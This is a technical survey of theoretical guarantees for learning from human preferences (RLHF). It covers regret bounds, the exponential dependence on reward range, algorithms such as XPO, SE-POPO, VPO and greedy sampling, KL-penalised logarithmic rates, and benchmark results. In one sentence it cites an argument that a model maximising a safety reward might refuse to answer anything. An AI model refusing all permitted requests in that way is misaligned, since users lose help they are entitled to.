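For H = 100, the token-level upper bound is 1,000 times Jia's whole-response bound if κ is the same. Much of this difference comes from the units. Jia limits the weights for a whole response to length B, so the response's reward is at most B. The token-level version allows a reward of up to B for each token, so the return can be as large as HB. Relative to the largest possible return, the token-level bound is only √H, or 10, times larger. But κ depends on the whole range of return differences, so for the same B it can be far larger with token-level rewards.

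The upper and lower bounds for token-level rewards differ by a factor of κ√H. Jia calls the upper bound nearly optimal, which is reasonable only if κ is small. The regret includes only the policy from step 4, not the exploratory policy.

Jia tested a practical version on two open language models, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2-7B. This version uses gradient steps instead of exact optimisation, and a penalty for fitting the comparisons badly instead of the confidence set. GPT-4 provided the preferences in place of people. The main runs had 300 episodes with 32 comparisons each, for 9,600 comparisons in total. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, on five benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics.

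| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 48.4 | 63.6 |
| DPO, fixed dataset | 49.7 | 65.9 |
| PPO, fixed dataset | 49.2 | 67.2 |
| Online DPO | 50.8 | 67.2 |
| Online PPO | 49.9 | 67.6 |
| Imitating the best of 10 responses | 49.6 | 67.5 |
| PbPO, whole-response reward | 57.1 | 71.8 |
| PbPO, token-level reward | 57.6 | 72.4 |

Token-level rewards did slightly better overall, although their regret bound is worse. The gap was largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where LLaMA2-7B scored 60.2% with token-level rewards and 58.1% with whole-response rewards. Whole-response rewards did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scoring 57.1% against 56.3%. After 100 episodes, the two versions had the same average on LLaMA2-7B. Removing either the exploratory policy or the pessimistic choice of reward model lowered final accuracy.

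These results don't contradict the theory, because the bounds describe the worst case and the experiments measured benchmark accuracy rather than regret. They don't confirm it either, because the bound is too loose to test here. The reward model was a linear layer on a frozen language model, as the theory assumes, but the last layer of LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 features, so with 9,600 comparisons d√K is about 400,000. Even without κ, this is about 20 times the largest total loss possible with whole-response rewards.

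### Comparing horizon exponents

A long horizon need not make learning harder if the total reward stays fixed. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, prove a regret bound of

Õ(√(SAK) + S⁸A³)

that does not contain H at all, not even in a logarithm. The leading term matches the lower bound for choosing a single action in each of S situations. The learner knows the rewards, which add up to at most 1 per episode, and the transition probabilities are the same at every step. If they could differ between steps, the learner would have more to estimate as H grew, and a factor of about √H would generally be unavoidable.

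For 10 states and two actions, the S⁸A³ in the second term is 800 million, so the bound falls below the trivial limit of K only after more than 800 million episodes. The result also doesn't apply directly to learning from preferences, because that requires estimating the reward.

The last column of the table puts the results on the same scale, with returns of up to H and the link function rescaled to match. The exponents describe how regret grows with H for a fixed number of episodes, or how suboptimality grows with H for a fixed amount of data. The results still make different assumptions about states, transitions and coverage, so a smaller exponent doesn't necessarily mean a better algorithm.

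| Result | Feedback | Largest return | Power of H as stated | Power of H for returns up to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and Xie, upper and lower bounds | One number per trajectory | H | 2 | 2 |
| Ren and Xie, upper bound | One comparison per pair | H | 2, plus growth through α and c | 2, plus growth through α and c |
| Xie and colleagues (2021), lower bound | One number per step | H | 3/2 | 3/2 |
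| Ren and Xie, every step must succeed, lower bound | One number per trajectory | 1 | Exponential number of trajectories | Exponential number of trajectories |
| Lancewicki and Mansour, known transitions, upper and lower bounds | One number per trajectory | H | 2 | 2 |
| Lancewicki and Mansour, unknown transitions, upper bound | One number per trajectory | H | 3 | 3 |
| Chen, Jia and colleagues, upper bound | One number per trajectory or one comparison per pair | 1 | 3/2 | 5/2 |
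| Jia, whole-response reward, upper bound | One comparison per pair | B | 0 | 1 |
| Jia, token-level reward, upper bound | One comparison per pair | HB | 3/2, plus growth through κ | 3/2, plus growth through κ |
| Zhou and colleagues, upper bound | Rewards known in advance | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pavlovic and colleagues, upper bound | One comparison per pair | H | 5/2 and 3, plus growth through κ | 5/2 and 3, plus growth through κ |

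## Why do some bounds grow exponentially with the reward range?

The powers of H compared so far leave out the curvature constant κ, which can grow exponentially with the range of returns. With κ included, a bound that looks moderate can require more comparisons than anyone could collect. Newer algorithms avoid some of this growth by choosing better comparisons, but some of it can be unavoidable when outcomes are random.

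### What a nearly certain comparison reveals

After n comparisons of two trajectories whose returns differ by x, the learner's estimate of the difference has a standard error of about √((2 + e^x + e^(−x))/n). The numerator is one over the slope of the logistic link at x, and κ is the largest value of this numerator.

| Difference in returns | Better trajectory wins | One over the slope | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
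|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 5 | 510 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 2.2 million |

The person picks the worse trajectory about once in 22,000 comparisons when the rewards differ by 10, and about once in 60,000 when they differ by 11. After 1,000 comparisons, the learner most likely hasn't seen the person pick the worse trajectory in either case.

If the reward at each of the H steps lies between 0 and 1, two returns can differ by up to H, and κ is about e^H. In a regret bound of κH^2.5√K, going from H = 10 to H = 20 multiplies H^2.5 by 5.7 and κ by 22,000. Treating κ as a constant turns this bound into O(H^2.5√K), which looks polynomial in H.

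### The constants of two published bounds

The guarantee for exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), an algorithm from 2024, shows the exponential factor openly. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, add one term to an online version of DPO. In each episode, XPO compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy μ. It then minimises the DPO loss plus

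α Σᵢ log π(τ̃ᵢ),

where the sum covers all the reference policy's responses τ̃ᵢ so far and α sets the strength of exploration. This term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy already produces, which leaves more for unfamiliar ones.

The term also makes XPO optimistic. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy for a given reward satisfies β log(π(τ)/μ(τ)) = R(τ) − V, where V is the highest penalised value available for the prompt. For a given return R(τ), a lower probability π(τ) therefore implies a higher V. XPO favours policies whose implied reward model has a high V, and it needs no explicit confidence set.

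Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail without such a term. In a problem with two responses, the reference policy may give the better one so little probability that the learner never tries it. With constant probability, the learner then loses at least 1/8 per episode on the penalised objective for the first exp(1/(8β))/2 episodes, which is about 134,000 episodes when β = 0.01.

XPO avoids this exponential dependence on 1/β. If the class of N policies contains the best penalised policy, the best policy XPO finds in K episodes has suboptimality of at most order

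(V_max + r_max) e^(2r_max) √(C_cov log(N/δ)/K),

up to logarithms in K. Here r_max is the range of returns, C_cov is the coverability of whole trajectories, and V_max limits the size of β log(π/μ). The factor e^(2r_max) is about 22,000 for r_max = 5 and 485 million for r_max = 10. The number of episodes grows as its square, e^(4r_max).

Xie and colleagues called this exponential dependence an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model and noted that all earlier guarantees had it too. It remained open whether any sample-efficient online algorithm could avoid it.

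The second bound, from Chen, Jia and colleagues, looks polynomial because it leaves out a constant that depends on how sharply people distinguish between returns. The bound is about C_cov dH³/ε² comparisons for multi-step problems with returns between 0 and 1. If γ is the sharpness, people choose according to σ(γ(R − R′)). Applying the bound to a task with a reward of up to 1 per step under the usual Bradley–Terry model requires dividing the returns by H and setting γ = H, which makes the omitted constant depend on H.

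The theorem does not give the form of this constant. But converting an error in a preference probability into an error in returns can multiply the error by 1/(γσ′(γ)), which is about 2,200 for γ = 10 and 24 million for γ = 20.

Measuring regret in win probabilities does not by itself remove the exponential growth. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures regret this way, but its exploration bonus is a confidence interval for the difference in returns, so its bound contains a term of order e^(O(S)) d√K, where S is an upper bound on the length of the reward's weight vector.

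### Weak proofs and weak comparisons

Suppose three responses have returns 0, 9 and 10, and the learner must determine which of the last two is better. Comparing them directly 510 times measures the difference in their returns with a standard error of 0.1. Reaching the same standard error by comparing each of them only with the worst response takes about 3 million comparisons for each. With 1,000 comparisons for each, there is an 84% chance that the worst response never wins, in which case the learner can't tell from the data which of the two good responses is better.

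An offline learner can't avoid the exponential dependence on the reward range if every comparison in its dataset pairs a response with a much worse one. An online learner can avoid it by comparing good responses with each other. Many proofs still give an exponential bound because they use κ, a constant set by the most lopsided comparison possible, even when the learner compares responses of similar quality.

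For XPO's way of choosing comparisons, the problem is not just a loose proof. Li and Yan construct a problem with three responses whose returns are 0, r_max − 2 and r_max. The reference policy gives each of the two good responses a probability of only 1/m. An optimistic learner compares responses from its current policy with responses from this reference policy. For penalty weights β of at most 1 and m up to exp(r_max/β), they prove that, with probability at least 1/64, the learner loses at least 0.01 per episode on the penalised objective until about episode

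min(m, e^(r_max)/2).

For r_max = 10 and m = 11,000, that is about 11,000 episodes. In the bad case, the reference policy always produces the worst response, which never beats a good one. The optimistic learner then assigns both good responses the maximum reward and plays them equally often. If the penalty is small, its regret is about 1 per episode.

Drawing both responses from the current policy avoids weak opponents, but the earlier VPO example shows that this can also lead to linear regret for exponentially many episodes, for a different reason. Until the good response appears in a comparison, its optimistic reward estimate is zero and the policy chooses it with probability at most e^(−r_max/β), or about two in a billion for r_max/β = 20. More informative answers about the two bad responses wouldn't help.

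### SE-POPO: replacing the opponent as the learner improves

Mingyu Chen, Yiding Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, answered the open question with an algorithm called SE-POPO. It works in stages, each with a fixed comparison policy. The reference policy is the first comparison policy. Each stage then proceeds as follows:

1. In each episode, the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the comparison policy, and a person compares them.
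2. It fits a reward model by maximum likelihood, plus a bonus for reward models under which the learner's policy would often beat the comparison policy.
3. It switches to the best KL-penalised policy for this reward model.
4. At the end of the stage, it picks one of the stage's policies at random, which becomes the next comparison policy.

The bonus is proportional to a win probability, so it stays bounded even when rewards are large. After n episodes, the learner's average win rate against the comparison policy is within about √(d log(N/δ)/n) of the best policy's win rate, where N is now the number of candidate reward models. The KL penalty adds a small term. This bound doesn't contain κ because the proof has not yet converted win rates into returns.

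How much return the learner loses for a given shortfall in win rate depends on the opponent. Suppose the best response has a return of 10 and the learner's response has a return of 9. Against an opponent with return 0, the best response wins 99.995% of the time and the learner's wins 99.988%, so the learner can barely detect its loss. Against an opponent with return 9, they win 73% and 50% of the time. Mingyu Chen and colleagues prove that if the learner's return exceeds the opponent's by at most 1, its loss in return is at most 20r_max times its shortfall in win rate.

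The first comparison policy may be far worse than this condition allows. But if the best response nearly always beats the comparison policy, any policy with almost the same win rate also nearly always beats it, and is therefore better by at least a constant amount. In the proof, each stage shrinks the reward gap between the comparison policy and the best response by about 1 on most prompts. With r_max = 10, nine stages bring the gap within 1, and the tenth produces the final policy.

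The total number of comparisons is

Õ(d r_max⁷ log(N/δ)/ε²).

For r_max = 10, the range factor r_max⁷ is 10 million, compared with about 2 × 10^17 for XPO's e^(4r_max). But Schlaginhaufen and colleagues need a number of comparisons proportional to κ, which is smaller than r_max⁷ for every whole number r_max from 2 to 21. Their exponential bound can therefore be the better one at moderate ranges, although the two results make different assumptions.

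The main assumption behind SE-POPO's bound is that the win probability is a weighted sum of d known features. A separate feature for every pair of responses would satisfy this, but d would then be enormous for a language model. Even if the reward is linear in a few features, Bradley–Terry win probabilities generally are not. Mingyu Chen and colleagues extend the result by replacing d with a more general measure, similar to the eluder dimension. The guarantee is then polynomial in the reward range only if this measure is, and the measure could grow exponentially, as Bakhtiari and colleagues showed the eluder dimension does for some logistic classes.

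### What the experiments tested

Mingyu Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds, using a trained reward model instead of human judges. The table shows the results after the third round. The first two columns give win rates against the starting model, as judged by the same reward model. The AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench scores come from a different judge, and the AlpacaEval 2.0 score corrects for response length.

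| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 score | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1% | 8.28 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2% | 8.21 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1% | 8.39 |

SE-POPO has the best result in every column, but most of the differences are small. Zhang and colleagues report nearly the same win rates on held-out prompts. Their margins of error are 0.5 to 0.7 points, about as large as the differences between methods. SE-POPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2.0 is larger than its margin of error. However, Mingyu Chen and colleagues chose the exploration strengths of XPO and SE-POPO by their performance on AlpacaEval, which may favour both over DPO. On nine academic benchmarks, SE-POPO was best on four, DPO on three and XPO on two.

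These experiments did not test the staged comparison policy. The practical version draws both responses from the current policy, as VPO does, and uses no exploration bonus in the third round.

A separate experiment with iterative DPO, more relevant to the theory, compared drawing both responses from the current policy with drawing one of them from the initial model. After three rounds, the win rates against the initial model were similar, at 91.2% and 89.4% respectively, but the average reward was −0.02 when both responses came from the current policy and −2.63 when one came from the initial model. (The paper's table for this experiment lists these two rewards in the opposite order, but its main results and discussion support the order here.) This fits the explanation that a weak opponent stops providing useful information once the learner beats it nearly every time.

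### Comparing successive policies

Li and Yan use the previous policy as the opponent in each episode. Their algorithm also measures optimism relative to the latest policy, so it favors responses whose advantage over that policy is uncertain. The comparisons then reduce the uncertainty that drives exploration.

Their regret bound depends on the penalty weight β, which trades reward against similarity to the reference policy. With no penalty, the regret for A possible responses is

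Õ((A^(3/2) r_max^(3/2) + A² r_max)√K).

For A = r_max = 10, with omitted factors set to one, this falls below the trivial limit of r_max K after 40,000 episodes. With a penalty, the bound is of order

m^β K^((β+1)/(β+2)),

times a polynomial in A, r_max and log K. There is also a lower-order term. Here m measures how strongly the reference policy disfavours responses that people clearly prefer. The power of K is 0.505 for β = 0.02, 0.67 for β = 1 and 0.92 for β = 10. Li and Yan note that InstructGPT worked best with β around 0.01 to 0.02, where the rate is close to √K. A poor reference policy also does little harm at such small values, since m^β is only 1.2 for m = 10,000 and β = 0.02.

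The rate worsens with β because the best penalised policy still sometimes plays bad responses. If the reference policy favours two responses equally and their returns differ by 10, the best penalised policy plays the worse one e^(−10/β) times as often as the better one. For β = 1, this ratio is 1 in 22,000, so a rough estimate of the difference is enough to rule out the worse response almost completely. For β = 5, it is about 1 in 7, so the learner has to know the difference more precisely, but it learns little about the size of the difference by comparing the two responses.

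Li and Yan conjecture that, with a penalty, the exponential factor can be removed only if regret grows faster with K. Two analyses of a simpler method, which always plays the best policy for its current estimate, are consistent with this. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) and *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) prove regret bounds that grow only logarithmically or polylogarithmically with K but contain the factors e^(1/β) and e^(2/β)/β, respectively.

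Li and Yan's result applies only to bandits. It covers a single prompt and treats all A responses as unrelated, so a bound polynomial in A is of little use for a language model, which can write an enormous number of responses.

### Which guarantees extend to multi-step problems

SE-POPO's bound allows many prompts but treats each complete response as one action. This is enough for language models that receive one comparison per pair of responses. Mingyu Chen and colleagues leave the token-level version open. XPO's guarantee covers any multi-step problem with deterministic transitions, even if the transitions are unknown, but it includes the exponential factor. The bound of Chen, Jia and colleagues also covers random transitions, but it is polynomial in H only if γ stays fixed as H grows.

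An older result, for the impractical algorithm PbOP of Chen, Zhong and colleagues, can give a polynomial guarantee for some multi-step problems. It limits how often the best policy would beat the policies played. If transitions are deterministic, the best policy's trajectory is never worse than the learner's. Because the logistic function is concave above zero, the lost return is then at most about 2r_max times the amount by which the best policy's win rate exceeds one half, for large ranges. PbOP's bound therefore gives a polynomial bound on lost return, as long as the eluder dimension does not grow exponentially.

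This argument fails when transitions are random. A policy that earns 10 with probability 30% and 0 otherwise has value 3, but it beats a policy that always earns 1 in only 49% of comparisons. The learner must know how large the differences in returns are to choose the better policy.

In some problems of this kind, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth. Suppose one policy always earns 1, while another reaches a top trajectory 8% of the time and otherwise earns 0. If the top trajectory has a return of 10, the first policy is better by 0.2. If it has a return of 15, the second is better by 0.2. The learner can distinguish these cases only by how often the top trajectory loses a comparison. Even with a return of 10, it loses to the trajectory with return 1 only about once in 8,100 comparisons, so the learner has an 88% chance of seeing no loss in 1,000 comparisons. If both possible top returns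 are raised and the 8% is lowered to match, the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with those returns. Changing the comparison policy doesn't help, because no other trajectory in this environment has a return close to the top one.

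## Does a penalty for leaving a reference policy improve the rate?

Most of the regret bounds so far grow at least as fast as √K. Language model developers usually maximise reward minus a KL penalty, and regret under this objective can grow as slowly as log K. However, this regret compares the learner with the best policy under the penalised objective, which earns less reward than the best policy without the penalty.

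### The best penalised policy

For a single prompt, the penalised value of a policy π is

J(π) = Σₐ π(a) r(a) − β Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/μ(a)),

where μ is the reference policy and β the weight of the penalty. Many papers write 1/η for β, so in their notation a larger η means a weaker penalty. Now reweight the reference policy by the exponentiated reward:

π_β(a) = μ(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives the identity behind DPO, r(a) = β log(π_β(a)/μ(a)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(a) in J yields

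J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_β).

The divergence is zero only if π equals π_β, so π_β is the unique optimum. If a learner computes the exact optimum π̂ for its estimated reward, it has no policy-optimisation error, so its loss, β KL(π̂‖π_β), comes entirely from error in the reward model. Kang (2026) writes penalised regret in this form in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*.

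Suppose two responses have rewards 1 and 0 and the reference policy gives them equal probability. The best penalised policy picks the better response 73.1% of the time when β = 1 and 99.995% of the time when β = 0.1.

### Why small reward errors cost so little

In this example with β = 1, a learner that overestimates the better response's reward by 0.2 picks that response 76.9% of the time and loses 0.0037 in penalised value. With an error of 0.1, it loses 0.00095, about a quarter as much.

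A second-order Taylor expansion of log Z shows that this holds in general. The loss is exactly

Var(r̂(a) − r(a)) / (2β),

where a comes from the best penalised policy for some reward between the estimate and the truth. The variance ignores any constant added to the reward, so comparisons can reveal everything that matters here.

Without a penalty, the loss can be as large as the error in the estimated reward. If the rewards of two responses differ by 0.1 and the estimate reverses their order, the learner always chooses the worse response and loses 0.1.

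Suppose the reward error after k episodes is about 1/√k. The table shows the total loss over episodes when each episode's loss is proportional to the error and when it is proportional to the error squared, with constants set to one.

| Episodes K | Sum of 1/√k | Sum of 1/k |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 199 | 9.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,999 | 14.4 |

The first sum grows as 2√K and the second as log K.

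### How the proofs reached log K

Xiong and colleagues began the analysis of iterative learning under this objective in 2023. They argued that maximising reward alone is the wrong target for a generative model, because a model that maximised a safety reward, for example, might refuse to answer anything. Their batch algorithm starts from an existing dataset if there is one, collects a fixed number of new comparisons with two policies, and refits the reward. The second policy can be the reference policy if the existing data already cover the relevant responses well, but otherwise it has to explore.

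Their method needs about d²/ε² comparisons for suboptimality ε, which is the usual rate without a penalty. The first proof of a faster rate came from Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. Their learner collects data with the reference policy, fits a reward, and then collects more data with the best penalised policy for that reward. With N candidate reward models, it needs about

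max(D²/β², 1/(βε)) × log N

samples. The coefficient D² measures coverage. It is the largest squared difference between two candidate rewards on any single response, divided by their mean squared difference under the reference policy. For D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the factor before log N is 10,000, compared with a million for 1/ε².

A lower bound of order min(1/(βε), 1/ε²) × log N also holds for learners that observe numerical rewards. The penalty therefore improves the rate only if the target ε is smaller than β. With β = ε = 0.001, it does not help.

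Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, removed the coverage condition. Their learner also observes numerical rewards. It fits them by least squares, adds an exploration bonus, and plays the best penalised policy for the result. Its regret is at most of order

(d_E/β) × log(NK/δ),

where d_E is a version of the eluder dimension that adds up squared uncertainties.

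The 2025 paper traces the older √K rate to proofs that drop the middle term, (ii), of the three-term identity. The example with an error of 0.2 suggests that the main cause is instead dropping term (i). In that example, terms (i), (ii) and (iii) are −0.1462, −0.0038 and 0.1537, which add up to 0.0037. Dropping term (ii) only doubles the bound, to 0.0075. An optimistic proof also drops term (i), which raises the bound to 0.1537. Terms (i) and (iii) nearly cancel, but the proof loses this cancellation by bounding them separately.

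Optimism still helps in the new proof. The variance formula involves a policy between the learner's and the optimum, and the learner never plays that policy. Zhao and colleagues show that if the estimated reward is optimistic, meaning nowhere below the true one, the mean squared error under the learner's own policy gives an upper bound on the loss. The learner collects data with that same policy, so the eluder dimension limits the total loss.

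To extend the result to H-step problems, the proof switches from the best policy to the learner's policy one step at a time. With action values between 0 and 1, the regret is of order H²d_E/β, up to logarithms, where d_E is now the sum of the dimensions of all H steps. The factor H² arises because the proof combines errors from all later steps into the error at one step, then squares it.

### Greedy sampling

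A learner can reach a logarithmic rate without an exploration bonus. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* analyses the following procedure for comparisons:

1. Draw one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. Ask a person to compare them, and fit the reward by maximum likelihood to all comparisons so far.
3. Use the best penalised policy for this estimate in the next episode.

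"Greedy" here means that the learner acts as if its estimate were correct. It still explores because its policy is random. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, any policy that could be the best penalised policy gives each response at least e^(−1/β) times its probability under the reference policy. For β = 1 this fraction is 37%, so the learner keeps trying responses that it currently estimates to be poor. For β = 0.1 it is about 1 in 22,000.

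The original bound contains the eluder dimension. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* replaces it with log K, using an argument that is easiest to follow for numerical rewards. The current estimate's squared errors under all past policies add up to at most order log(NK/δ), so in episode k their average is at most about log(NK/δ)/k. Any two candidate policies give a response probabilities that differ by at most a factor of e^(2/β), so the error under the policy in the variance formula can be larger only by that factor. Summing 1/k over the episodes gives regret of order

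(e^(2/β)/β) × log K × log(NK/δ),

and the bound for Bradley–Terry comparisons has the same form.

The exponential factor makes this guarantee useless for weak penalties. The same paper proves that optimistic learning from comparisons has regret of order min(d_E/β, √(d_E K)), up to logarithmic factors. The table compares the bounds for d_E = 100 and a million episodes, with the common factor log(NK/δ) set to one.

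| Penalty weight β | Greedy bound | Optimistic bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 67 billion | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | about 10^90 | 10,000 |

At β = 0.01, the optimistic bound has risen to √(d_E K), the rate without a penalty. The penalty improves this bound only if K exceeds d_E/β². At β = 0.02, which is within the range that worked best for InstructGPT, this threshold is 2,500 episodes per dimension. Zhao and colleagues suggest in their 2025 paper that the logarithmic rate helps explain why language models improve with only tens of thousands of samples. But at β = 0.02 and with rewards between 0 and 1, 50,000 samples exceed the threshold only if d_E is below 20, and a reward that is linear in a language model's last-layer features has thousands of dimensions.

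The simulations show the same pattern on a very small scale. With numerical rewards, three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward models, greedy sampling had lower regret than optimism under strong and moderate penalties, but higher regret under weak ones. In the 2025 experiments on comparisons, with six responses, five features and β = 1, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimism.

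These greedy bounds count only the learned policy's response. In the two-response example with β = 1, the reference policy loses 0.12 per episode in penalised value. The averaged regret defined at the start would include half of this loss, which adds up to 60,000 over a million episodes, however well the learned policy performs.

A penalty also improves the rate of greedy learning from a fixed dataset. The number of comparisons needed to reach suboptimality ε grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², so halving ε takes twice as many comparisons instead of four times. This number is also proportional to e^(2/β)/β and to the largest factor by which a pair can be rarer in the dataset than in samples from the reference policy.

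### Value-incentivised preference optimisation

VPO, the optimistic algorithm from Li and Yan's counterexamples, also uses the penalised objective, but its bound grows as √K. Chen and colleagues derive its loss function in their monograph. VPO favours reward models with a high optimal penalised value, measured relative to the calibration policy's expected reward so that an added constant cancels. The formula for the best penalised policy turns this difference into

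−β E[log(π(a)/μ(a))], averaged over responses a from the calibration policy.

This expression no longer contains the reward, so a learner can optimise the policy directly, as in DPO. Online, VPO minimises the DPO loss plus

αβ E[log π(a)],

where α sets the strength of exploration. XPO adds a similar term for responses from the reference policy. For a fixed dataset, VPO's term changes sign and keeps the policy close to the calibration policy, which makes the learner pessimistic.

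For rewards that are linear in d features of length at most 1, with weight vectors of length at most r_max, the regret is at most

Õ(e^(2r_max + r_max/β) √(CdK)),

where C is the largest ratio between the calibration and reference policies' probabilities for any response. Chen and colleagues point out that the √K rate matches that of standard bandits with numerical rewards. The constant is much worse. With r_max = 1, C = 1 and d = 10, the exponential factor is 20 for β = 1 and 163,000 for β = 0.1. In the second case, the bound falls below K only after about 265 billion episodes. Part of this exponential growth is a property of VPO itself, as Li and Yan's example showed.

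### What the rate implies for reward

A learner can lose much more reward than its penalised regret suggests. In the two-response example, if the learner underestimates the better response's reward by 0.2, its penalised regret is only 0.0042, but its expected reward is 0.041 below that of the best penalised policy. The learner stays closer to the reference policy than the best penalised policy does, so it incurs a smaller penalty, which offsets most of the lost reward.

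Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference between two distributions by the square root of their divergence, which limits how far the two measures can differ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and total penalised regret over K episodes is R, the learner's total reward is at most √(KR/(2β)) below the best penalised policy's. With R = 10, β = 1 and a million episodes, the bound is about 2,200. A logarithmic bound on penalised regret therefore gives roughly a √K bound on the shortfall in reward.

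The best penalised policy also earns less than the policy that always plays the best response. With β = 1 in the example, it loses 0.27 per episode, or about 270,000 over a million episodes. In general, the learner's regret in true reward is at most its penalised regret plus

βK log(1/μ(a⋆)),

where a⋆ is the best response.

If the goal is true reward, the learner can choose a smaller β for a longer run. For the optimistic bound d_E/β, the best choice is β = √(d_E/(K log(1/μ(a⋆)))), which makes the total regret at most 2√(d_E K log(1/μ(a⋆))), up to logarithms. This rate is again √K, so the logarithmic results do not contradict the √K lower bounds for unpenalised reward.

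The greedy bound is less useful for this purpose. Over a million episodes, it is below K only if β is above about 0.2. At that value, the additional loss can be 1.4 per episode if the reference policy produces the best response once in 1,000 attempts, which is more than the range of rewards. This additional term is a worst case, and the best penalised policy loses very little if the best response's reward exceeds the others' by much more than β. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, it loses 0.000045 per episode.

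### Preferences without an underlying reward

People's preferences may be cyclic, so that A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No reward function can describe this. Theorists instead consider a game between two policies, in which each tries to win comparisons against the other and pays a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The game has a unique equilibrium at which both players use the same policy π:

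π(a) ∝ μ(a) exp(P(a beats π)/β).

The win probability replaces the reward, and it depends on the policy itself. A learner's loss is the equilibrium value, 1/2, minus the penalised score of its policy against that policy's strongest opponent.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* gave the first logarithmic regret bound for this game, improving on the √K bound implied by an earlier analysis. The later greedy paper reduces the β-dependent factor from e^(3/β)/β + e^(9/β)/β³ to e^(1/β)/β. For β = 1, the factor falls from about 8,100 to 2.7. The later paper also proves a version of the bound without the eluder dimension, which has the factor e^(3/β)/β and an extra log K.

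These proofs use the exponential formula for the equilibrium, which is specific to the KL penalty. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) show that the fast rate does not depend on this formula. They allow any strongly convex penalty (one that curves upwards at least as much as a quadratic), including negative entropy and the chi-squared divergence. In their model, the probability that one response beats another is a link function applied to φ(a)ᵀΘφ(b), where φ lists a response's d features and Θ is an unknown matrix. Swapping the responses changes the sign of φ(a)ᵀΘφ(b), and the model can represent cyclic preferences.

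The proof considers the learner's policy π̂ and the best opponent π̃ for it:

1. The learner's loss X is at most the error in its estimate of how often π̂ beats π̃. The penalties cancel.
2. In a match between π̂ and itself, the win rate is always 1/2, so the estimate has no error. The main part of the error is therefore at most the distance between π̂ and π̃ times the error e in the estimated matrix.
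3. Because the penalty is strongly convex, an opponent far from π̂ must gain a lot over copying π̂. The squared distance is therefore at most of order X/β.

Together, these steps give X ≤ e√(X/β) + e², up to constants. Solving for X shows that it is at most of order e²(1 + 1/β), so the loss is again second order.

To turn this into a regret bound, Lee and colleagues assume that the available responses have sufficiently diverse features. They measure this diversity by a positive constant C_min, and the bound weakens as C_min gets smaller. The regret of greedy sampling is then

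Õ(min(d⁴(log K)²/(βC_min), d²√(K/C_min))).

This bound has no factor exponential in 1/β, but it depends strongly on d. For d = 10, β = 1 and C_min = 0.1, with omitted factors set to one, the logarithmic part becomes the smaller of the two only after about 35 billion episodes.

When Θ has low rank 2r, a learner can first explore and then commit to one policy. Its regret is of order √(rK/β)/C_min² or r^(1/3)K^(2/3)/C_min^(4/3), whichever is smaller. This bound grows faster with K than the logarithmic one, but it does not contain d explicitly.

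### When regret stays bounded

Kang proved in April 2026 that the total regret of greedy learning can stay within a constant, however many episodes the learner plays. The result is for what the paper calls temperature-zero regret, which is how much less reward the fitted reward model's top-ranked response has than the best response, added up over episodes. The responses that the learner actually samples for comparison don't count toward this regret.

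Temperature-zero regret suits a developer who will later use the reward model to pick a single best response, but it leaves out most of the loss for users who read the sampled responses during training. In the two-response example with β = 1, this regret is zero once the reward model ranks the responses correctly, but the best penalised policy still shows the worse response 27% of the time.

The theorem requires that the true reward belong to the learner's class and that the learner fit the reward by exact maximum likelihood. The class must also be compact, which roughly means that a finite number of rewards can approximate every reward in it to any chosen accuracy. Under every reward in the class, the best response to almost every prompt must beat all the others by at least a fixed margin.

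Kang shows that, under these conditions, a wrong candidate reward either still picks the best responses or falls short of the best by at least a fixed amount on average. Every candidate that falls short also predicts comparisons worse than the true reward does, by at least a fixed amount. The KL penalty keeps each sampling policy within a constant factor of the reference policy, so new comparisons can still distinguish these candidates from the true reward. The chance of fitting one of them therefore falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, and the sum of these chances stays finite. By the same reasoning, about log(1/ε) comparisons in a fixed dataset from the reference policy are enough to bring expected regret below ε.

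The bound may still be large. If the chance of a wrong choice after k comparisons is e^(−k/1,000), the sum over all k is about 1,000. Kang's compactness argument proves that the fixed amounts are positive but does not show how large they are.

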